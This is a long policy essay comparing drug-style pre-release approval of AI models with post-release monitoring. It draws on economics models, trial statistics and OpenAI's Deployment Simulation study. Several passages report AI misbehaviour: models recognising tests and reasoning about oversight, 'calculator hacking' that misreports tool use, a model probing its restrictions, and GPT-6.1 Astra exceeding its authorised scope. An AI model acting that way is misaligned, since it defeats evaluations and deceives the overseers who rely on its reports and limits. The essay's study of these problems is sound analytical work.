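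The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. That seems about right for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for permission. Anthropic's case was closer to a recall, because people were already using Fable when the government acted. The government did not publish the standard a model had to meet in either case. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes FDA-style approval but thinks this improvised system may be worse, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds through an established process.

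The White House finished its testing framework in August but would not say who had seen the contents or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

By then Trump had turned to a separate voluntary accord, which six AI companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he described the approach as "self-policing", less than five months after Hassett's remark about drugs. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on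 Thursday*. None of this requires a developer to prove anything to the government before release. Several bills in Congress would, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*.

### Safe for what, and how safe?

Critics of approval say AI models are too unlike drugs for it to work. Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that a drug has fixed chemistry and measurable risks, whereas a model's behaviour depends on a nearly infinite range of inputs and uses. He doubts that a government office could certify models as safe if their own developers can't stop them from making things up. The AI Now Institute partly agrees. It considers a general-purpose system hard to evaluate for safety and effectiveness because nobody knows all the ways people will use it.

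The difference is real, but Lyons overstates it. Thalidomide's chemistry was fixed too, and its makers sold it for a specific purpose, yet it caused a disaster through effects they had never measured.

More importantly, a regulator doesn't have to test every use. It can choose a few catastrophic ones and test how much the model helps with them, regardless of what most customers use it for. The Gottheimer bill takes this approach. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. These tests wouldn't address medical spam or unfair hiring software, so those harms would need review of particular applications, or monitoring.

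Tests before release can find a serious danger in a general-purpose model. Anthropic's own tests found one in Mythos, and the company held the model back although no government had ordered it to. Lyons takes that decision as proof that reputation and commercial interest are enough, but we can infer little from it about what the next company will do when a rival is about to launch.

The lack of an agreed standard is a harder problem. Londoño complains that nobody in the industry knows what would make the government consider a model "safe" or "dangerous". Even *Certified Safe* says that somebody still has to write a comprehensive list of requirements and devise reliable experiments for each.

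Drug regulators judge safety drug by drug, weighing harms against benefits, so they may accept a side effect in a cancer drug that they would never allow in a headache pill. An AI regulator could likewise replace the question of whether a model is "safe" with narrower questions that can be answered. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has for decades published export-control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She wants public thresholds for AI capabilities too.

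Some American proposals have instead used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A developer can check before training whether a model will exceed that threshold. De Mooy would use it only to decide which models to examine, because changes that require little computation can make a model more capable after training without exceeding the threshold.

Supporters of approval reply, more boldly, that the standard will come once companies need it. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If a developer couldn't sell a model without evidence about its dangers, it would have to pay for research into how to measure them.

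That is plausible over a decade or two, but the regulator needs some test to start with, and a bad one can do harm. Massengill's elixir passed the company's own tests. A certificate based on tests as irrelevant as those would give what Lyons calls "a false sense of security". If the regulator refused every model until better tests existed, it would avoid that mistake but keep useful models from everyone.

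Lyons also warns that established companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups, and so may welcome rules that keep rivals out. Requiring review before release only for the largest models would limit this problem. *Certified Safe* puts the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, so $5 million of tests would have added no more than 5%. Reviewing every application, as an FDA-style system might, would burden small firms much more.

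Finally, a regulator needs a rule for what happens when the review period ends and safety is still uncertain. The Brennan Center points out that government testers and a developer may disagree about how serious a vulnerability is, and that repairs take time even when they agree, which makes 30 days a short period. De Mooy wants a model's release to go ahead when the period expires unless the government invokes a defined legal power and gives its reasons. The Gottheimer bill also contains this kind of default, which protects companies from an agency that fails to act on an application. The 1938 Act worked the same way, and thalidomide would have gone on sale in the United States if Kelsey had let 60 days pass without objecting.

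## The case for setting review by what monitoring can catch and undo

A basic toxicity test would have prevented the deaths from Massengill's elixir, but a tester reading GPT-3's output would not have discovered that people would use it for medical spam. People who hold the third position accept both points. They would make pre-release review stricter the more harm monitoring would fail to stop in time, provided that review can find the faults that cause such harm.

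To apply this, a regulator has to compare a day of review with a day of unnoticed harm. The formula below does so crudely.

### When a gate is worth having

Suppose a product has a chance p of containing a serious fault, and that a faulty product does h units of harm a day once people use it. The harm goes on at that rate for D days, the detection delay plus the response delay. Then somebody stops the share w of use that anyone can stop, and the rest stays harmful for another T days. Some faults also do an amount of harm K all at once, before anybody can respond. In total, a fault that gets out does

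h × (D + (1 − w) × T) + K

units of harm.

A gate prevents that harm only if the product has the fault and the gate finds it. Let s be the share of serious faults that the gate finds. Review also has a price, because for t days people go without a benefit of b a day, and the review itself costs C. So a gate is worth having when

s × p × [h × (D + (1 − w) × T) + K] > b × t + C.

Both sides need the same unit, such as years of healthy life gained or lost.

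Take some invented numbers. The gate finds half of serious faults (s = 0.5), and the product has one chance in ten of containing one (p = 0.1). A faulty product does 100 units of harm a day, the product brings 20 units of benefit a day, and review takes 30 days. Leave out C and K for now. The review then costs 600 units of lost benefit, whatever the fault is like. What it saves depends on how fast monitoring works and how much it can undo:

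| Fault | D | w | T | Harm if it gets out | Gate saves | Gate pays if s × p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to spot, easy to stop | 10 days | 1 | n/a | 1,000 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Quick to spot, impossible to stop | 10 days | 0 | 365 days | 37,500 | 1,875 | 0.016 |
| Slow to spot, easy to stop | 1,950 days | 1 | n/a | 195,000 | 9,750 | 0.003 |

For the fault that is quick to spot and easy to stop, review before release causes twelve times the losses it prevents, so monitoring alone is the better choice. Supporters of early release usually have something like this case in mind. If nobody can stop people from using the product, the same review prevents three times the losses it causes.

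Surprisingly, the gate is worth about five times as much for the slow fault as for the unstoppable one, even though the maker can withdraw every unit of the product, because more than five years pass before it withdraws any. Vioxx stayed on sale for about that long. Being able to switch off an AI model doesn't help until somebody knows there is a reason to, yet arguments about AI tend to focus on whether the developer can. With these numbers and complete recall, the gate becomes worthwhile once the delays exceed 120 days.

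The same arithmetic shows how long review should last. Suppose another 30 days of testing would raise the share of faults found from 50% to 60% but lose another 600 units of benefit. For the slow fault, the extra month saves 1,950 units and is well worth it. For the unstoppable fault, it saves only 375, so the regulator should stop after the first month.

A review that finds nothing is worthless however grave the harm, because s multiplies everything on the left-hand side. If a fault would do 100,000 units of harm at once and no existing test can detect it, a 30-day review would lose 600 units of benefit and prevent nothing. The developer must then choose between releasing the product and withholding it. At p = 0.1, the expected harm from release is at least 10,000 units, while a product that stays useful for a year brings 7,300 units of benefit, so the developer should withhold it until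 a test can detect the fault.

The formula ignores the possibility that a gate might reject a harmless product by mistake, in which case people lose the benefit for much longer than t. It also adds up harm and benefit without considering who gets which. The customers of a hacking tool enjoy b while strangers suffer h, and a favourable total doesn't answer Mizrahi's complaint that those strangers never agreed.

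### What makes a firm stop

D includes the response delay, which a firm may have little reason to keep short. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models a firm that earns the same profit whether its product turns out good or bad for society. Without regulation, the firm would start selling at once and never withdraw the product. For such a firm, D has no end, however good the monitoring, unless someone else can order the product off the market.

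The regulator in the model updates its confidence that the product is good as evidence comes in. It approves the product if its confidence rises high enough and gives up if its confidence falls too low. Testing continues while its confidence is between those levels. After approval, it withdraws the product if its confidence falls to another threshold, lower than the one for approval. For instance, a regulator might approve at 80% confidence and withdraw at 40%. At 60%, it would leave a product already in use on the market but would not approve a new one.

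A regulator that releases a product early, planning to reconsider later, will need worse news to remove it than it would have needed to keep it off the market. This difference makes sense, though it looks inconsistent. Before approval, the regulator can still get more evidence from tests that expose few people. After approval, the evidence comes from use, so withdrawal ends both the benefits and the learning.

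Henry and colleagues find that regulators should be lenient about both approval and withdrawal when a good product, such as a COVID-19 vaccine, would benefit society far more than it benefits the firm. Otherwise the firm, which pays for the testing, may not test at all. In their basic model, however, withdrawal costs nothing and ends the harm completely, which amounts to assuming w = 1. The case for leniency therefore fits hosted models better than open-weight ones.

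The threat of a lawsuit can also lead a firm to stop, or to take more care from the start. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four considerations for deciding when society should rely on liability and when on safety rules: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

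A frontier AI developer usually knows its model better than any government office does, which is a reason to let it judge the risk and pay for its mistakes. But it may be unable to pay for all the damage. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer can expect to pay at most $1 million, or 1% of it. Victims of a cyberattack may also be unable to prove which model the attacker used.

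Regulation has a weakness too, because a regulator without good information will set the wrong standard. Shavell (1984) therefore concluded in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that society generally gains from using both. Under the conditional position, courts could handle much of the modest harm that can be traced to a company able to pay, and regulators could focus review before release on harms too large for any company to compensate.

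A harder problem for this position is that p may depend on whether products are reviewed before release. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that can act only after a product reaches the market. The firm has limited resources, and using them to investigate possible harms lowers its chance of finishing the product. The regulator can also investigate, fine the firm for a known harm, and sometimes ban a product without proof of harm.

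Rules that work best after release destroy a firm's incentive to investigate before it. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose harm nobody has established. A firm that discovered a harm would only be fined, so it doesn't look. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. Evidence could then win the firm permission to sell, but the fines that lead the regulator to make efficient decisions would take all the profit, so again the firm doesn't look.

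This should worry anyone who wants to relax review because monitoring is good. If a developer responds to lighter review by doing less of its own testing, p rises and the old estimate of the review's value is too low. Figueroa and colleagues find that competition makes each firm investigate less than a monopolist would, although several firms together may investigate more. They had in mind products that are hard to modify once a harm is known, which describes published model weights fairly well but hosted models less well, because their developers can repair them.

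### Learning by waiting and learning by use

So far p has stayed fixed while the regulator decides. In practice, people learn more about a product over time, which can be a reason to wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave economists the standard account of why irreversible choices deserve extra caution.

A hypothetical dam would permanently flood a valley and yield 10 units of benefit in each of two decades. By the second decade, people will know whether the undisturbed valley is worth 36 units to them or nothing, which are equally likely. Waiting a decade to decide yields 23 units on average, since half the time people keep a valley worth 36 and half the time they build the dam late and get 10. Building now yields 20, and never building yields 18 on average. Waiting is the best option because it lets the planner learn what the valley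 is worth before deciding whether to flood it.

Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that the original argument assumes the information arrives with time, whether or not anybody builds. They called this "independent learning". For AI, it would mean researchers could discover a model's dangers without the public using it.

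Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. A sector should switch only when its extra output today exceeds

μ × λ × η × L,

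where μ is the current probability that a disaster is on its way, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, η is the chance that the sector would be stuck, and L is what the sector would lose by being stuck.

In their illustration, μ is 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is one half, so their product is 0.005. In the sector with the least to lose, L is about 50 years of the old technology's output. Even that sector should therefore wait at first until the new technology produces 25% more than the old one. The required gain falls as years pass without a disaster and people become more confident.

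At the resulting pace, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and a short delay matters little when the future gains are so large. When damages are small, faster progress speeds adoption up instead.

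These figures illustrate the mechanism and should not serve as a timetable. But Acemoglu and Lensman also reach a conclusion close to the conditional position. Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too quickly. If the government cannot tax each sector separately, it can still help by banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough, while leaving other sectors free to use it.

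Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops the assumption that learning is independent of use. In his two-period model, people can discover a technology's harm only by adopting it, and they are more likely to discover it if more people adopt the technology in the first period.

In an invented example, a technology at full adoption brings 10 units of benefit per period, but there is a 30% chance that it also does 35 units of damage per period. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of −0.5, so a cautious regulator would refuse it. But full adoption also reveals whether the technology does the damage. If the regulator can reverse the decision, it has a 70% chance of gaining another 10 units in the second period and otherwise loses nothing more. This adds 7 to the expected value, for a total of +6.5, so the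 regulator should release the technology despite the small expected loss at first.

If adoption is irreversible, the regulator learns the truth but cannot act on it. Full adoption is then worth −1 over the two periods, and never adopting is worth zero. Adopting halfway is worth more than either, about +1.1, because the regulator has a fair chance of discovering the harm and, if it does, is left with only half of it.

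So Gans supports early release when people can learn things from real use that they can't learn in a laboratory, and the release can be reversed. Irreversibility makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, although a pessimistic one can still benefit from trying the technology on a limited scale. He expects laboratory tests to work well when what they study behaves the same way in real use, and less well when people change their behaviour in response, as students might once they have a chatbot.

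These economists therefore disagree largely about facts that differ from one harm to another. Testers can check before release whether a model helps design a pathogen, and waiting for the result only delays the release, but they can't test in the same way how a million schoolchildren will use the model. A regulator could reasonably demand laboratory evidence about pathogen design before release and rely on monitoring afterward for use in schools.

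Even then, reopening a decision is not always wise. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities, such as company mergers, that reveal their effects only after they begin and are costly to undo. They work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to review a decision again. Supporters of provisional release for AI, by contrast, tend to assume that a right to reconsider can only help.

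### Widening access in steps

Staged release puts the halfway option into practice. It lowers h during D because fewer people are exposed before anyone discovers the fault.

Suppose surgeons cannot safely remove a medical implant, and its possible fault has the numbers given for the unstoppable fault in the table. If every patient who could use the implant gets it at once, the expected harm is 3,750 units (a one-in-ten chance of 37,500). If surgeons first give it to 5% of those patients and notice the fault within ten days, h falls from 100 to 5 and the expected harm falls to about 190. A 30-day first stage loses 570 units of benefit, because the other 95% of patients have to wait. This is far less than the roughly 3,560 units of expected harm it prevents, and the result is better than the gate's, which misses half of the faults.

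Staged release works only if monitoring finds the fault before the stage ends. Suppose doctors recognise the pattern only after 1,000 units of harm. That takes ten days at full use but 200 days at 5% of use, so a 30-day stage would end with the fault undiscovered and everybody reassured. A developer can avoid this by watching early users more closely than it could watch everyone, or by making the stage longer.

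Staging also helps less when somebody can stop all use immediately. With the same numbers, the product brings 20 units of benefit a day against an expected harm of 10. Restricting it to a random 5% of users gives up 19 units of that benefit to avoid 9.5 units of expected harm. Staging makes more sense if the developer can pick early users who gain more than average or are less likely to do harm.

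Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to the organisations in Project Glasswing. A hospital's security team has much to gain from a model that can find security holes, and the team is unlikely to attack anyone.

Anthropic could switch the model off, as its shutdown of Mythos and Fable in June showed, but that ability would not have been enough. Much of the damage from a break-in belongs in K, because closing a thief's account does not get back the patient records he has already copied from a hospital.

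With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took a different approach. It released the model but restricted access to its cyber capabilities, so most users got the model without its most dangerous skills. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list five ways to limit a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous after release:

- blocking particular users
- capping how often people can use the model
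- restricting its capabilities or features
- forbidding certain uses
- shutting it down

Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, while OpenAI mainly restricted what most users could do with Astra. These controls work both before and after wide release.

OpenAI's approach withholds less benefit from users. Someone who wants help with a chemistry problem can get it without delay, even though the model is also good at hacking. But the approach is more fragile, because ordinary Astra users are already talking to the model and only the restriction keeps them from its cyber skills, whereas people outside Project Glasswing have no authorised access to Mythos Preview. The harm ordinary users can do depends on whether that restriction holds, so restricting capabilities reduces the need for one kind of review but requires the developer to test the restriction before release.

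The developer learns little about criminals from either arrangement. Months of use by hospital security teams could reveal that Mythos Preview is unreliable or breaks things, but not how extortionists would use it. Even if the first users were typical, a small trial without incident would be weak evidence that the next stage will be safe. In Gans's model, if 5% adopt a technology that has a 30% chance of being harmful and no harm appears, that chance falls only to about 29%.

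A developer also has to repeat the calculation when the product changes, even if the underlying model has not changed since its safety tests. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that raises the hourly limit on requests to its model. The higher limit makes it practical to run programs that let the model work through long tasks by itself, and people use them for political sabotage and to steal secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit, except for emergency services and other customers it has already approved.

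That exception points to a limit on w. Customers come to depend on a model, and cutting them off can itself do harm. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallback systems in advance and to include the right to restrict access in their contracts. A developer may be able to stop all use safely on the day of release but only part of it a year later.

### When nobody knows the numbers

One objection is that nobody knows s, p and K when the choice has to be made. Working out what share of serious faults a gate finds requires knowing how many it missed. The chance of a fault is hard to estimate if nobody has listed the faults, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. There is no record from which to estimate K for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that their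 own model's results also depend on a few quantities that nobody knows well.

Supporters can partly answer this by pointing out that a regulator often needs to know only whether a number is above or below some threshold. The last column of the table gives the threshold for s × p. For the fault that is quick to spot and easy to stop, it is 0.6, so even a perfect gate would be worthwhile only if the product had more than a 60% chance of being seriously faulty. Few people would call for review on that basis. For the slow fault, a perfect gate is worthwhile if the chance of the fault is above about 0.3%. People who disagree about whether p is 2% or 20% can therefore agree on both decisions.

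This answer fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose a 30-day review costs 600 units and would find half of the faults that could cause a catastrophe, and the chance of such a fault is one in 10,000. The review is then worth having only if K is above 12 million. A developer could put K at one million and a critic at 100 million, and neither could prove the other wrong. The formula shows where they disagree, but they would be back to arguing about the burden of proof.

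The delays and the share of use that can be stopped are easier to measure. A developer can run drills, time its response to past incidents, and count the customers it could cut off within an hour. It seems fair to require these figures from a developer that wants lighter review before release because its monitoring is good. A regulator could check them, but it cannot check a guess about K.

But past incidents make monitoring look faster than it is, because they include only the faults that somebody has recognised and leave out those that take longest to notice. After a thousand days on sale, the product with the slow fault would still have counted as safe.

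## What testing before release misses

Supporters of early release doubt that review finds many of the faults that matter. For medicines, they can point out that a trial typically enrolls a few thousand people at most, so even careful testing may miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

### The rule of three

If none of the n people in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained this "rule of three" to fellow surgeons, twelve years after the Canadian statistician Hanley published it. Say each patient has a chance r of suffering the harm. One patient escapes it with probability 1 − r, and all n escape it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only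 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n.

If no patient in a trial of 3,000 suffers a particular harm, the drug could still cause it in up to about 1 patient in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would not appear in about 74% of trials that size. If five million people then took the drug, about 500 of them would suffer that harm.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the surgeons had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Even so, the upper limit for the true rate ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

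Only people who take the drug count towards n, and those who take it briefly reveal little about the effects of long-term use. For drugs that treat long-lasting conditions that are not life-threatening, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) gives the minimum numbers in the first two columns below. The last column applies the rule of three to them.

| People who take the drug | For how long | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
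|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | More than a single dose | 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 | 6 months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 | 1 year | 1 in 33 |

A harm that takes a year to develop could therefore affect 3% of patients without appearing in a trial programme that met the guidance. The FDA suggests a larger programme in some cases, such as when animal studies point to slow harms or healthy people will take the drug. But most trials behind FDA approvals involve fewer than 1,000 patients, observed for six months or less, according to Fortune (2017).

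The rule also overstates what trials can detect, because it assumes that doctors would recognise a single case as caused by the drug. That is reasonable for severe liver injury, which rarely happens spontaneously, but not for a heart attack. If a drug raises the rate of heart attacks from 1% to 1.5%, a trial with 1,000 people in each group will on average record 15 with the drug and 10 without it, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. The FDA adds that it is common for almost all long-term data to come from studies with no comparison group.

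Trial patients also differ from the people who will later take the drug. Researchers sometimes leave out the very old, people with other diseases and people on other medicines. Trials are tightly controlled, so staff are less likely to confuse two drugs with similar names. After approval, doctors may prescribe a drug for purposes nobody tested. If a doctor gave suzetrigine to a patient with back pain for six months, the late-stage trials would be a poor guide, since nobody in them took it for longer than two weeks.

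Enrolling more patients in a trial would not reveal every side effect. The FDA notes that many antidepressants affect sexual function, and that routine monitoring in trials can underestimate these effects or miss them entirely. Patients may not mention them unless asked, so a better questionnaire would help more than enrolling another thousand patients.

### What turned up after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been withdrawn for safety reasons, given a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or made the subject of an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

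Of the 123 events, only 3 were withdrawals, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications, so they don't mean that the FDA got one approval in three wrong. If the FDA had known about these risks from the start, it would probably have approved most of the drugs anyway and put the warning on the label. The delay still mattered, because an earlier warning could have spared some patients. The count leaves out any harm that nobody had recognised by 2017.

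The share of drugs with a later safety event depends heavily on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%, but it included ordinary additions to a label's warnings and precautions. Only two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers treatments for rare diseases, also found 69%, counting labelling changes. None of those drugs was permanently withdrawn for safety reasons, although sales of one, ponatinib, stopped for two months because of life-threatening blood clots.

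*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, is the closest successor to Downing's study. It uses nearly the same definition but finds a smaller share of medicines with later safety actions, 130 of the 560 approved from 2001 to 2019, or 23%. According to AJMC, 1.4% of the medicines, about eight, were withdrawn for safety reasons.

Studies elsewhere found similar results. In Europe, 53 of 185 new medicines had a safety communication or withdrawal in at least one of four countries, and five left the market, according to *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*. *How safe are new drugs?* found more withdrawals in Canada, where 22 of the 528 substances approved from 1990 to 2009 left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons.

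So trials regularly miss serious risks, but they seldom miss one that makes a regulator regret approving the drug. Downing and colleagues also found that medicines with accelerated approval had later safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other medicines, after adjusting for other differences between the drugs. One plausible reason is that the FDA approved them on less evidence. If so, more trials before approval would have found some of those risks.

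### A billion users

An AI developer can run a million test conversations far more easily than a drug company can recruit a million patients, but its product may also reach far more people. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, a fault that affects one in a million of them each week affects 1,200 people a week. By the rule of three, the developer could exclude a fault that common only after simulating three million users without seeing it.

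Even three million tests would help only if they resembled real use, and most AI tests aren't designed to. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, developers usually write test prompts by hand, generate them artificially, or pick real prompts because they are difficult. Such prompts are useful for finding out whether a model can fail, but the results reveal little about how often it will.

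One of OpenAI's regular tests, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. On this test, the unsafe rate for extremist content was zero for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In actual use, however, the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

### Models that recognise a test

A medicine has the same chemistry in a trial as in ordinary use, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* warned of this in general terms, and OpenAI researchers have since measured how easily one model can distinguish tests from real use. They had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as one or the other, a method used earlier in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025). The model labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the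 transcripts from each standard set of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use.

These figures sound worse than they are. The researchers asked the model directly whether it was being tested, which doesn't happen in an ordinary test, and it seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or mathematics competition problems. Recognizing a test also matters less when the test measures mathematical ability than when it measures whether the model will deceive its overseers.

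GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated for its behaviour in 26.8% of transcripts from the deception tests, against 0.018% in real use. The researchers also looked for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming. It appeared in 62% of the deception tests and 76% of the tests for cheating on tasks, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. They judged that this reasoning influenced the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations.

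If a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, passing a test is weak evidence of how it will behave after release. More tests of the same kind won't help, because the model can detect those too.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's answer to both problems is Deployment Simulation, which it described in June 2026. The developer replays conversations from an earlier release with the new model in place of the old one:

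1. It takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. AI graders count how often each known kind occurs, and the developer uses that rate as its forecast.
5. After release, the developer measures real conversations in the same way and checks the forecast.

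Nothing quite like this is possible with medicines, because nobody can go back and give last year's patients a different drug to see what would have happened.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated transcripts as tests, almost the same share as for real ones, so the method largely avoids the problem of models recognising when they are being tested.

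The simulation also predicted fairly well whether a problem would grow or shrink. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports a success rate of 92%, against 54% for standard tests, or 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Those 13 cases involve only prohibited content, and only changes in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests, called Challenging Prompts, in 16. The simulation still did better, but with only 13 cases behind the 92%, one more mistake would have lowered it to 85%.

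Forecasting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better than that assumption mainly where rates had changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

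The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The previous model did this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The 92% excludes this error because the comparison covers only problems that both methods measure, and Challenging Prompts has no test for calculator hacking.

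Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit found it when the researchers later simulated that release. OpenAI had already released the model, so this is evidence that the method could have caught the behaviour beforehand. The researchers made forecasts before seeing the results only for GPT-5.4. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model was released, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real data.

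### What old conversations can teach

Deployment Simulation is strong evidence that monitoring one model can improve the review of the next. It turns records of use into a test that resembles use, which raises the share of faults found before release. It also bears on the dispute over whether lessons carry over between models, because what people had asked GPT-5.2 was evidently a good guide to what they would ask GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors came instead from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the tools behaved. With a perfect match, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

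That supports OpenAI's view that its models form a continuous series, at least within the GPT-5 family. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model can run a business for a week, people will ask it for things that nobody asked a chatbot, and old conversations won't contain those requests.

A more basic limitation is that testing can miss rare faults. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages, so the one-in-a-million fault that reaches 1,200 people a week would probably go unnoticed. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias afterwards, but this works only if somebody knows which conversations are risky.

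The sample also leaves out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, programmers who build on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and everyone who has refused to let OpenAI use their data. People with something to hide are probably more likely to use temporary chats or refuse to share their data. The method examines one reply at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up over weeks of conversation, such as the harm a model might do by flattering a user the way GPT-4o did.

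Models that act on their own are also hard to test because the developer can't run an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it damages them. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second AI model to simulate the tools, and tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, when a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the second model also had the original session, the code, examples of past tool responses and other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. The July 2026 model that looked for ways around its restrictions shows why such sessions need testing.

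Outsiders can make some of these forecasts, but less accurately. When the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent reviewer would do better with recent conversations from the company under review. A regulator checking a developer's forecasts could reasonably demand access to those conversations, with protection for users' privacy.

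### What gates catch

Studies of approved drugs count the dangers that trials missed, but they leave out the drugs that trials stopped. Going by the FDA's typical figures for each phase, 222 approvals would correspond to roughly 3,200 to 3,800 drugs entering phase I. About 3,000 or more of these would have dropped out during trials, compared with the 3 withdrawn after approval. This estimate is very rough, and many of those drugs presumably failed because they didn't work, not necessarily because they were dangerous. But even if only one in twenty was dangerous, trials would have kept about 150 dangerous drugs off the market.

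By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a harm that affects 1 patient in 100 is almost certain to occur at least once among 3,000 people who take a drug. Trials are good at finding harms that are common, quick and easy to recognise, which are the ones that would hurt the most people in the first weeks of sale.

Testing before release can catch common faults in AI models too. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A model with that fault might delete files in one folder when it only had permission to tidy another.

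A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, but that can't explain why a model behaves badly. Developers should therefore give more weight to a failure than to a pass. OpenAI's tests can't show how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done.

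## How monitoring detects harm, and how long it takes

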